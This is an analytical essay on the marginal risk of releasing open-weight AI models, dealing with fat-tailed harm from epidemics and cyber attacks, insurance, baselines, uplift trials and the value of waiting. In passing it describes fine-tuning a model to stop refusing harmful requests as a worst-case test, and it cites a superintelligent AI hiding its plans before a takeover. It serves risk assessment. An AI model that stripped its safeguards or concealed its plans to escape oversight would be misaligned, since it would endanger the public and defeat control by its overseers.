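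### Indices below 1 on a finite planet

Most of these estimates of α are below 1. For such values, the mean is infinite if event size has no cap, and depends heavily on the cap if it has one. When the cap is far above the smallest event, the mean grows roughly in proportion to the cap raised to the power 1 − α.

| Harm | Source | Tail index | Effect on the mean of a cap ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
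| Deaths in terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 1.38 | Almost none |
| Casualties in chemical and biological attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 0.5 | 3.2 times higher |
| Deaths in epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 2.4 times higher |
| Epidemic deaths per head of population per year | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 1.9 times higher |
| Victims of shared cyber incidents | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 | 1.8 times higher |

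Cirillo and Taleb accept that the world's population limits the death toll, and say the mean only appears infinite. They transformed the data to account for a maximum of 7.7 billion deaths per epidemic, and estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, showed how much the mean depends on the transformation. He kept the index at 0.62 and the population at 8 billion, and varied only how the tail ends. The mean death toll for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. It was 18.3 million when he excluded events above the cap, and 29.9 million when he counted their deaths only up to the cap. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave a result near the top of the range because it concentrates probability just below the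 death of everyone on Earth, which Corral calls unphysical. The lowest figure is also hard to believe, because it comes from a cutoff at about 80 million deaths, and the Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people.

Historical data can't show which of these versions is right. Most of them differ noticeably only above a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing even one that large. He concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. He seems right about the data, but a regulator still has to decide, and an elevenfold range is more useful for that than calling the mean infinite.

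Insurers cover risks with similar tail indices in other lines of business. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* lists an index of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and values well below 1 for some commercial property at Lloyd's of London. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays on each claim, which keeps its expected loss finite, but it doesn't cap the losses of the people harmed in a disaster.

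### A test of the dismal theorem

In *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), the economists David Anthoff and Richard Tol used a tail index to test whether Weitzman's dismal theorem applies to climate change. They studied the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. If the theorem applies, the expected damage is infinite, and a large set of estimates should have a tail index of 1 or below. Their method relies on a generalised central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many draws behave even when the mean is infinite.

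They ran three well-known climate-economy models many times with uncertain inputs and estimated the index of the results. Two of the models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates and with most ways of estimating the index. A separate analysis of published social-cost estimates gave it qualified support. The dependence on the discount rate is awkward, because Weitzman's proof works for any positive weight on the future.

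The test has two limitations. A simulation can only be as fat-tailed as its inputs and damage formula allow, so a modeller who rules out extreme damage will find a thin tail whatever the climate is really like. Economists who publish estimates also read one another's work and share models, so their estimates aren't independent draws.

A version for AI misuse would still be worth running. An analyst could take a model of lone-attacker epidemics, such as Righetti's, sample its uncertain inputs many times and estimate the tail index of the simulated deaths. If the index were below 1, developers would learn that their own assumptions make the expected harm depend on the cap, even before anyone debated whether those assumptions were correct.

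### Whether the past is a guide

Most biological attacks by non-state groups killed nobody, but that is compatible with almost any tail. In Clauset and colleagues' data, the average deadly attack killed about four people, and the same distribution includes the 11 September attacks. The failures are better evidence that attacks seldom succeed than that the tail is thin. A low success rate lowers the added probability of a disaster, but not necessarily the severity of one that happens.

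The stronger reason for optimism is that societies respond to harm as it unfolds. Henderson and colleagues argue that such responses may thin the tail of cyber losses. As news of the NotPetya attack spread, companies it hadn't yet reached switched off their computers by hand. Many early forecasts of Covid-19 were too high partly because they ignored changes in people's behaviour, and Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without those changes. But a response can only help if people notice the danger in time, and an attacker can try to delay detection.

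However, the historical tail index for terrorism comes almost entirely from attacks with weapons that harm only the people near them. To kill ten times as many people with bombs, an attacker needs more bombs or a much more crowded target, while a pathogen that spreads can do so without either. Once a deliberate attack had started an epidemic, the disease would keep spreading from person to person, so past epidemics are the more natural guide to its severity. Software flaws are similar, since one flaw in a widely used program exposes every organisation that runs it. On this reasoning, an index near 1.4 suits misuse that stays local, and one around 0.6 or 0.7 suits misuse that spreads. Natural pathogens are still an imperfect guide, because nobody designed them to kill or chose where to release them.

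The motives of past attackers may also bias the record. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two kinds of attacker on the financial system. Attackers who want money go after targets at the edge of the system, where the damage is capped, while those who want destruction strike shared infrastructure and cause a larger loss, M. If the second kind succeeds with probability p, the average loss in the worst fraction p of outcomes is M, whatever the losses from ordinary crime.

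The result follows almost directly from the assumption that M exceeds any harm a thief would cause, but the practical point is still a good one. Thieves produce nearly all the incidents in the data, so collecting more incidents of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong tail. If AI gives destructive people abilities that only well-organised criminals used to have, past incidents will be an even worse guide to future harm. How much a single release contributes to this has to be estimated separately.

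### What insurers see in AI losses

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, they total $100 million in an average year and almost never exceed $150 million. If all the companies instead depend on one AI model with a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that hits everyone at once, the average is the same, but in about one year out of a hundred the losses total $10 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that actual deployments are concentrated, with three providers supplying the models behind more than 80% of them.

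Most of the insurance industry's exposure to AI agents is in existing cyber and liability policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage, and nobody has priced it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model providers for now, because these could hit too many customers at once. They also believe insurers could offer explicit cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shares data and standards. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, which may explain some of the optimism about the market but also makes the call for exclusions more credible.

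Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting fatter, since the worst incidents have progressed from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many more people use AI than in 2022, and the largest of many events tends to be bigger than the largest of a few even when the tail index stays the same. Their argument about speed is more convincing. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so by the time insurers have enough claims to estimate the tail, those claims come from systems that customers no longer use.

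Trout and colleagues are also more worried than Henderson and colleagues about a loss of about $100 billion. After the attacks of 11 September, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. A similar withdrawal after an AI disaster could turn $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. For the most extreme harms, including biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure, they don't expect ordinary insurance to be enough. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

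## How much one release changes the tail

The case for withholding a model depends on how much its release adds to the chance of a disaster. If it adds nothing, even a very fat tail is no reason to withhold the model, because the same danger exists without it. Researchers have tried to measure the added risk by giving AI models to novices, polling experts and training a model to be as dangerous as possible. All of these methods need a baseline, and depending on the baseline, the same release can add almost nothing or nearly all of the risk.

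### The marginal-risk standard

The marginal-risk standard for open models dates from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that anyone could already find online. They asked analysts to follow six steps: identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties.

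Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six could still be right but hadn't shown that open models increased the risk. The standard doesn't always favour release. In their own analysis, open models added a lot to the production of fake sexual images of real people, a conclusion based on harm that had already happened. They also found that open models added little to the automated search for software flaws, but that conclusion is now out of date for frontier models.

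The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, adopted the standard in a report to the White House that July. NTIA counts the risk from publishing a model's weights as marginal only if it exceeds three others: the risk if the weights stayed closed, the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and the risk from weights that are already public. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

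NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. Its report called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, the first step Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

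### Rivals' models as the baseline

Developers now use at least two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one as a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023, and the other as a world that includes the riskiest models already available. It reports that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the large difference between the groups might have disappeared if the comparison group had used a competitor's model of similar ability instead of the internet alone.

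*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 considered competitors' models. OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. It could relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Meta's test was much weaker. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model, so two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other existed.

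The 2026 frameworks from Anthropic and Google still leave room for the companies to cite rivals when deciding whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft, but Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether the code allows this for safety measures.

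The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI helped write, bases the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, and one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but the best closed models are an odd baseline for misuse, because an open model six months behind them could still be the most capable model that an attacker can run without being monitored. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by setting lower danger thresholds for open models and by testing what an attacker could get out of the weights after further training.

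### What models add to a novice's ability

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks attempting biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

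With only nine successes, this comparison can't rule out even a doubling. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, which suggests that some of them might have succeeded with more time.

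AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The study was small, with one group of 10 people and another of 47. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

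The two results are compatible if much of the difficulty lies in practical skills that a text answer doesn't supply. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For this reason, the laboratory trial is the better guide to what novices could do in 2025, although it may understate what they could do now. Models have improved since then, and users may get better at using them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't yet getting all the help available.

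Neither study measures the tail. Helping more novices complete a known task raises the probability of an attack, Δp in the marginal sum, but the studies don't measure how many people an attack would kill. A trial with novices also can't detect whether a release lowers the tail index by helping skilled groups.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can at least consider harm directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a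 top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that models had already reached some of these capabilities by the time the forecasts appeared. It also reports that experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and developers put safeguards on their models. Screening would still work against users of open models, but safeguards wouldn't reliably stop them.

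The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. They also expected that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

This allows a rough conversion from laboratory results to risk. If risk rises linearly with the improvement, the trial's estimate of 1.4 implies a 10% increase, from the experts' 0.3% to 0.33%. The top of the trial's range, 2.62, would raise it to about 0.42%. Linearity is only a guess, and forecasters were predicting the risk that would accompany a strong trial result, which is not quite the same as the risk the models would cause. Even so, the conversion suggests that the frontier models of mid-2025 added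 a few hundredths of a percentage point to the yearly risk, and probably not much more than a tenth of a point.

These forecasts are about AI models in general, so they provide little information about any one release. They also use a single death toll, which isn't enough to estimate the tail. Asking forecasters about a second death toll would help. If they thought that AI added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths and 0.12 points to the risk of one with 10 million, the added risk would fall by a factor of ten as the death toll rose by a factor of a hundred, which implies a tail index of 0.5.

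### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

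According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company decided to release the model after concluding that an attacker could not bring it up to the company's High threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk, and that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Even the retrained versions generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

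Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might still add a small amount of biological capability, and admitted that they hadn't retrained the rival open models in the same way. This probably made the rivals look weaker than they would be after an attacker retrained them, and gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But gpt-oss did significantly better than all the open rivals on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If troubleshooting is what stops most attackers, similar scores on the other tests are less reassuring.

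This is still some of the best public evidence about a single release, because OpenAI tested what the model could do after its weights were modified, as well as how it behaved as released. But a few points on a biology test don't translate into a probability of disaster, and OpenAI didn't try to estimate one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a comparison with existing models relies on a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

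### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing open models that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because it depends on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

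Greenblatt says that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000 deaths, either the added probability must be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic must kill 100 million people. Greenblatt doesn't specify which he means, but he mentions that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail and that one attack could inspire others.

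The next table shows how much the tail could affect expected deaths. One column treats Covid-19 as the smallest event, with an added yearly chance of exactly 0.1%. The other uses a smallest event of 100,000 deaths and the median expert's increase of 1.2 percentage points. Both apply the earlier formula for bounded damages, with a cap of 8 billion deaths.

| Tail index (α) | Expected deaths a year, Greenblatt's inputs | Expected deaths a year, experts' forecast |
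|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60,000 | 2,400 |
| 1.35 | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 170,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.67 | 330,000 | 99,000 |

Greenblatt's total therefore requires only a moderately fat tail. The experts' forecast gives about the same total if the index is 0.67, which is within the range estimated for epidemics. The agreement is mildly encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the experts considered what AI models could do whether or not anyone published the models' weights.

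If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt calculates that publishing the weights would offset this only if it raised GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models in closed form, and he doubts that it would. He would still tolerate such releases because he thinks they reduce larger risks from AI.

A reader compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with the historical toll of epidemics. The reader estimated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which corresponds to 2.36 million deaths a year in a population of 8.23 billion. Greenblatt's figure would increase that by 4.24%. The reader didn't claim to know whether this increase was too high or too low.

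The comparison shows that the estimate isn't wildly out of scale, but the small percentage shouldn't reassure anyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The 100,000 deaths would be just as bad if natural epidemics killed nobody. The average of 2.36 million is also unreliable, since it comes from only 124 years of data on a very fat-tailed process.

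Greenblatt's estimate covers all open models at this level of ability together, so a developer that publishes one of them still needs to know how much of the harm to attribute to its own release.

### Ten models and one risk

Suppose ten developers have similar models, and publishing any one of them would create the 0.1% yearly risk of the illustrative release. An attacker needs only one model, so publishing the other nine adds almost no risk. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk given the other nine, even though the ten releases together create the whole risk.

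This happens only if the risks overlap. If ten laboratories each have a separate 0.1% yearly chance of leaking a pathogen, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is almost 1%, and a careless laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to the others. Misuse of similar open models overlaps much more, because the number of capable attackers limits it, and a second model doesn't increase that number.

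An analyst can assign an overlapping risk by order of release, attributing all of it to the first developer and none to the others. NTIA's comparison with weights that are already public works this way. The analyst can also divide the risk equally, here 0.01% each. For identical models, equal shares match the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each model adds over every possible order of release. Or a regulator can judge one policy for all ten models by comparing the total harm with the total benefit.

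These methods can lead to different decisions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the severe model of harm is right, so the shared risk costs $28.3 billion a year. If the ten models serve different users, each might bring $10 billion of benefits, for a total of $100 billion. If they are close substitutes for legitimate users as well as for attackers, the benefits overlap too, and the total might be only $10 billion.

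| How the analyst assigns the harm | Separate benefits ($100 billion in total) | Overlapping benefits ($10 billion in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model, given the other nine | Release all ten, for a net gain of $71.7 billion | Release all ten, for a net loss of $18.3 billion |
| By order of release | Release none | Release none |
| Equal shares | Release all ten | Release none |
| One policy for all | Release all ten | Release none |

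When the benefits overlap, judging each model given the other nine makes every release look harmless, even though the ten together are a net loss. Judging the models in order of release fails when the benefits are separate. The first release brings $10 billion but is charged with $28.3 billion, so it fails. The next developer is then first in line and fails for the same reason, so nobody publishes. But if one developer ignores the rule and publishes, all the others pass.

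Equal shares give the same answers as a single policy in this example, but only because the models are identical and the analyst knows that there are ten. A company could also reduce its share by persuading others to publish similar models. Judging all ten releases as a single policy is the most reliable method, but it requires someone with authority over all ten developers, and no one has that authority. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

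When nine equivalent models are already public, a developer deciding whether to release a tenth should count only the harm it would add to the other nine, because withholding it would prevent nothing more. That added harm may not be the right measure for assigning blame. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when any two would have been enough to cause it. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the disease.

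The nine models also have to be equivalent for attackers. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this: attackers know about the riskier model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely to hold. If there is a 1% chance that the tenth model creates a separate risk as large as the original one, its expected cost on the severe model of harm is $283 million a year. This is small compared with $10 billion of separate benefits, but it could be decisive if the tenth model does little that the other nine don't.

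### Small steps

Each release is usually slightly more capable than the last, and the baseline rises with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many minor additions could eventually lead a developer to release an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to use earlier open releases as the baseline for new ones.

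Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule permits any release that adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk from models already available. If developers publish ten models a year that each add the maximum, the yearly risk rises by 0.1 points every year. After five years it is 0.5 points higher, or five times the risk of the illustrative release, even though every developer has followed the rule.

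The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* makes this objection and adds that a developer can pass any such test by moving at the same speed in smaller steps. It also argues that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A commenter showed that this can be badly wrong when several developers could each cause the same harm. In the commenter's example, which concerns AI that escapes control, each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and if one or more such systems are built, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies. Two developers together create an 86.4% risk of catastrophe. Adding a third developer raises the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, far less than one-third of the total.

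The author accepted the correction, but it strengthens the objection to marginal risk, because each additional developer can pass a marginal test more easily when the disaster is already more certain.

One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example at the technology of 2023, and limit the total rise in risk since then. All developers would share this limit, and releasing in smaller steps would not help them stay under it. The limit would still need a defensible number, and some authority would have to divide the permitted increase among developers. Tse and colleagues make the milder recommendation that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold.

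### Whether rivals would release anyway

The argument that withholding a model is pointless because rivals will publish an equivalent one depends on how soon they can do so. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap now seems to be near the short end of that range. Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, about level with the best public models from early that year, and concludes that the gap may be quarters rather than years. That comparison is about general ability, and the gap for dangerous biological or cyber skills could be longer or shorter.

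The argument about rivals is largely correct for a model no better than existing open ones, subject to Williams and colleagues' conditions, but it is much weaker for a model at the closed frontier. Publishing GPT-6 Astra's weights when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026 would have given attackers something no open model offered. If open models trail by about half a year, attackers may get an equivalent in the first half of 2027 anyway, but the release would still have added several months of risk.

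The decision to release or withhold matters less if a rival would soon publish an equivalent, but the better choice doesn't necessarily change. If the rival's equivalent of the illustrative release would come six months later, withholding gives up $5 billion of benefits and, on the severe model, avoids about $14 billion of expected harm, compared with $10 billion and $28.3 billion over a full year. Benefits and harms shrink in proportion, so withholding remains the better choice on the severe model and the worse one on the mild model. Delay is more valuable if defenders use the time well. If six months of preparation permanently cut the risk by a tenth, it would avoid another $2.8 billion of expected harm a year on the severe model.

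Rivals' plans can also change. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer may therefore be wrong to assume that everyone else will publish immediately. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that such assumptions could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

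Closed releases may also help rivals catch up. The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If copying on this scale works, part of the marginal risk of a closed release comes from the open model that a rival later trains on its outputs. A developer that ignores this underestimates the risk of its release, and may then cite the rival's model as a reason to relax safeguards on its next release.

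## Whether there will be warning before irreversible harm

Nobody can recall published model weights, so a developer that expects to learn more about the danger may do better to wait. The marginal cost-benefit calculation omits this option because it compares releasing a model only with never releasing it. The value of waiting depends on whether a usable warning will arrive before the worst harm.

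### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out this value for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner who can develop a wilderness now or later but can never restore it, and who will learn more about what the land is worth untouched. An owner who ignores the coming information will develop too readily. Arrow and Fisher called the value this owner leaves out quasi-option value. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, and in a companion article he called the result the irreversibility effect. The effect doesn't depend on risk aversion, since even someone who cares only about the average outcome should give up something to keep the choice open.

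The illustrative release shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the AI model would be useful for ten years, with no discounting. There is a 10% chance that the severe model of harm is right, and everyone learns whether it is after one year. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Choice | Mild model is right | Severe model is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | gain of $99.8 billion | loss of $183 billion | $71.5 billion |
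| Wait a year, then publish only if the mild model is right | gain of $89.8 billion | 0 | $80.8 billion |
| Offer access now and withdraw it if the severe model is right | gain of $99.8 billion | loss of $18.3 billion | $88 billion |

Publishing now easily passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $9.3 billion more. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule for such cases, which is to go ahead only if delay costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here a year's delay costs $7.15 billion, and the information is worth $16.5 billion because in one case out of ten it avoids nine years of losses.

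Economists confusingly use the term "option value" for both of the larger sums in this comparison. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, which is $16.5 billion here. In the theory of business investment, option value is the net advantage of preserving, which is $9.3 billion here, and only this second figure can be used to decide whether to wait.

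Waiting is better than publishing when the severe model's weight is above about 5%, but the ordinary test rejects the release only when that weight is above 35%. Between those weights, an analyst who overlooks the option to wait will recommend publishing too early.

Access that the developer can withdraw does better still, because it provides benefits during the year of learning. It would be better than waiting even if it provided only 30% of the benefits of open weights in that year. Withdrawing access can't undo a disaster that has already happened, so the table still shows a loss under the severe model.

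These results depend on learning the truth quickly. If that took more than about two years, publishing now would be better than waiting. A one-year wait would be justified only if the chance of learning the truth in that time were above 43%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Delay also gains little if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model.

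### When expecting to learn justifies caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) finds that expecting to know more soon is often not a reason to take fewer risks now. In its model, society consumes a product in two periods, and part of what it consumes in the first remains toxic in the second. Between the periods, research reveals something about how toxic the product is. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects better research.

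Better research has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. A society that can adjust to the news expects to be better off later, so it worries less and consumes more now. But its later consumption will also swing more with the news, and people often respond to an uncertain future by holding something back. The second effect is stronger only if

P > 2A

where A = −v″/v′ is absolute risk aversion, P = −v‴/v″ is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly people save against future risks, and v is utility. Under power utility, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes η < 1. The value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible fails it. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of η from 0.1 to 100, so the condition isn't absurd, but it is demanding.

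Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues represent it by assuming that society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their numerical example with η at 0.5, going from no information to the best information they tried cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this limit, and to less than 2 with it. At an η of 1, information matters only because of the limit. At an η of 2, the two effects conflict, and better information can either raise or lower consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility justifies caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which under power utility again means a high η.

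The ten-year example avoids this problem because it has an all-or-nothing choice and counts every dollar equally. That reasonably describes a developer deciding whether to publish one model. A government deciding how far to let AI spread through the economy, when the damage could make everyone much poorer, is closer to the situation Gollier and colleagues describe. In that case, expecting to know more next year isn't enough to justify restraint.

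### What a quiet year teaches

The example assumed that the correct model of harm would be known after a year. Watching for disasters would not reveal it, because both models give the same 0.1% yearly chance of an event. A year without an event would leave the weight on the severe model at 10%. Even if the severe model made events ten times as frequent, ten years without one would lower its weight only to 9.2%.

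We would learn much more from one actual event. If it killed barely more than 1,000 people, the weight on the severe model would fall from 10% to about 3%. With 10,000 deaths, the weight would rise to 47%, and with 100,000, to 97%. But there is only a 1% chance of any such event in ten years.

The knowledge therefore has to come from tests, near misses or smaller attacks. If a test showed that the AI can't help anyone start an epidemic, the severe model of harm would lose most of its support. For near misses, Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, along with compulsory reports of severe AI incidents. This could capture failures that hurt nobody and never lead to an insurance claim. But people who try to build weapons don't report their failed attempts, so it would miss most failed misuse.

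### Whether small attacks come first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects small attacks to provide warning of larger ones. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, once they begin, and cites the attacks of 11 September, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He concludes that campaigners should use political capital on advance restrictions only if waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He thinks waiting would be too late for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready, but not for criminals using open-weight models.

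If such models make hacking easy, he expects some billions of dollars in damage, followed by a ban. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attacker who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might then kill two, and he expects governments to panic at that point. He doesn't claim that open weights are safe, and he doubts they can last, but he would rather let events show this than fight a strong coalition in advance.

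Alexander says the best counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI is only slightly helpful. If, for illustration, AI's contribution to an attack doubled every four months, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take three years. If attempts came once every five years on average, there would be a 55% chance of none in that time. If they came twice a year, the chance would be about 0.25%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. The first reply is plausible but untested. The second holds only if governments alarmed by hacking would also restrict models that are dangerous mainly in biology.

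When the tail is very fat, small attacks aren't common enough to give reliable warning of large ones, a further difficulty that Alexander doesn't discuss. Suppose again that the power laws in the illustrative release continue down to attacks with 50 deaths, and that governments end the danger immediately after the first such attack. Over ten years, this would avoid roughly three-quarters of the expected harm under the mild model but only about 2% under the severe one, because such attacks are much rarer under the severe model. Even if governments acted after the first attack with two deaths, they would avoid only about a tenth of the expected harm under the severe model.

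An absence of small attacks could be a bad sign. If the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths is 0.1%, five years without any attack that killed 50 people would raise the weight on the severe model from 10% to about 45%. In practice, those five years would also be evidence that attacks of every size are rarer than the analyst thought, which is better news. But they wouldn't justify the usual inference that a large attack is unlikely because there have been no small ones.

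Alexander's argument is much stronger for hacking than for pandemics. Criminals attack computer systems all the time, so people would quickly notice a more dangerous tool from the losses it caused, and most of those losses would be limited.

### After the warning

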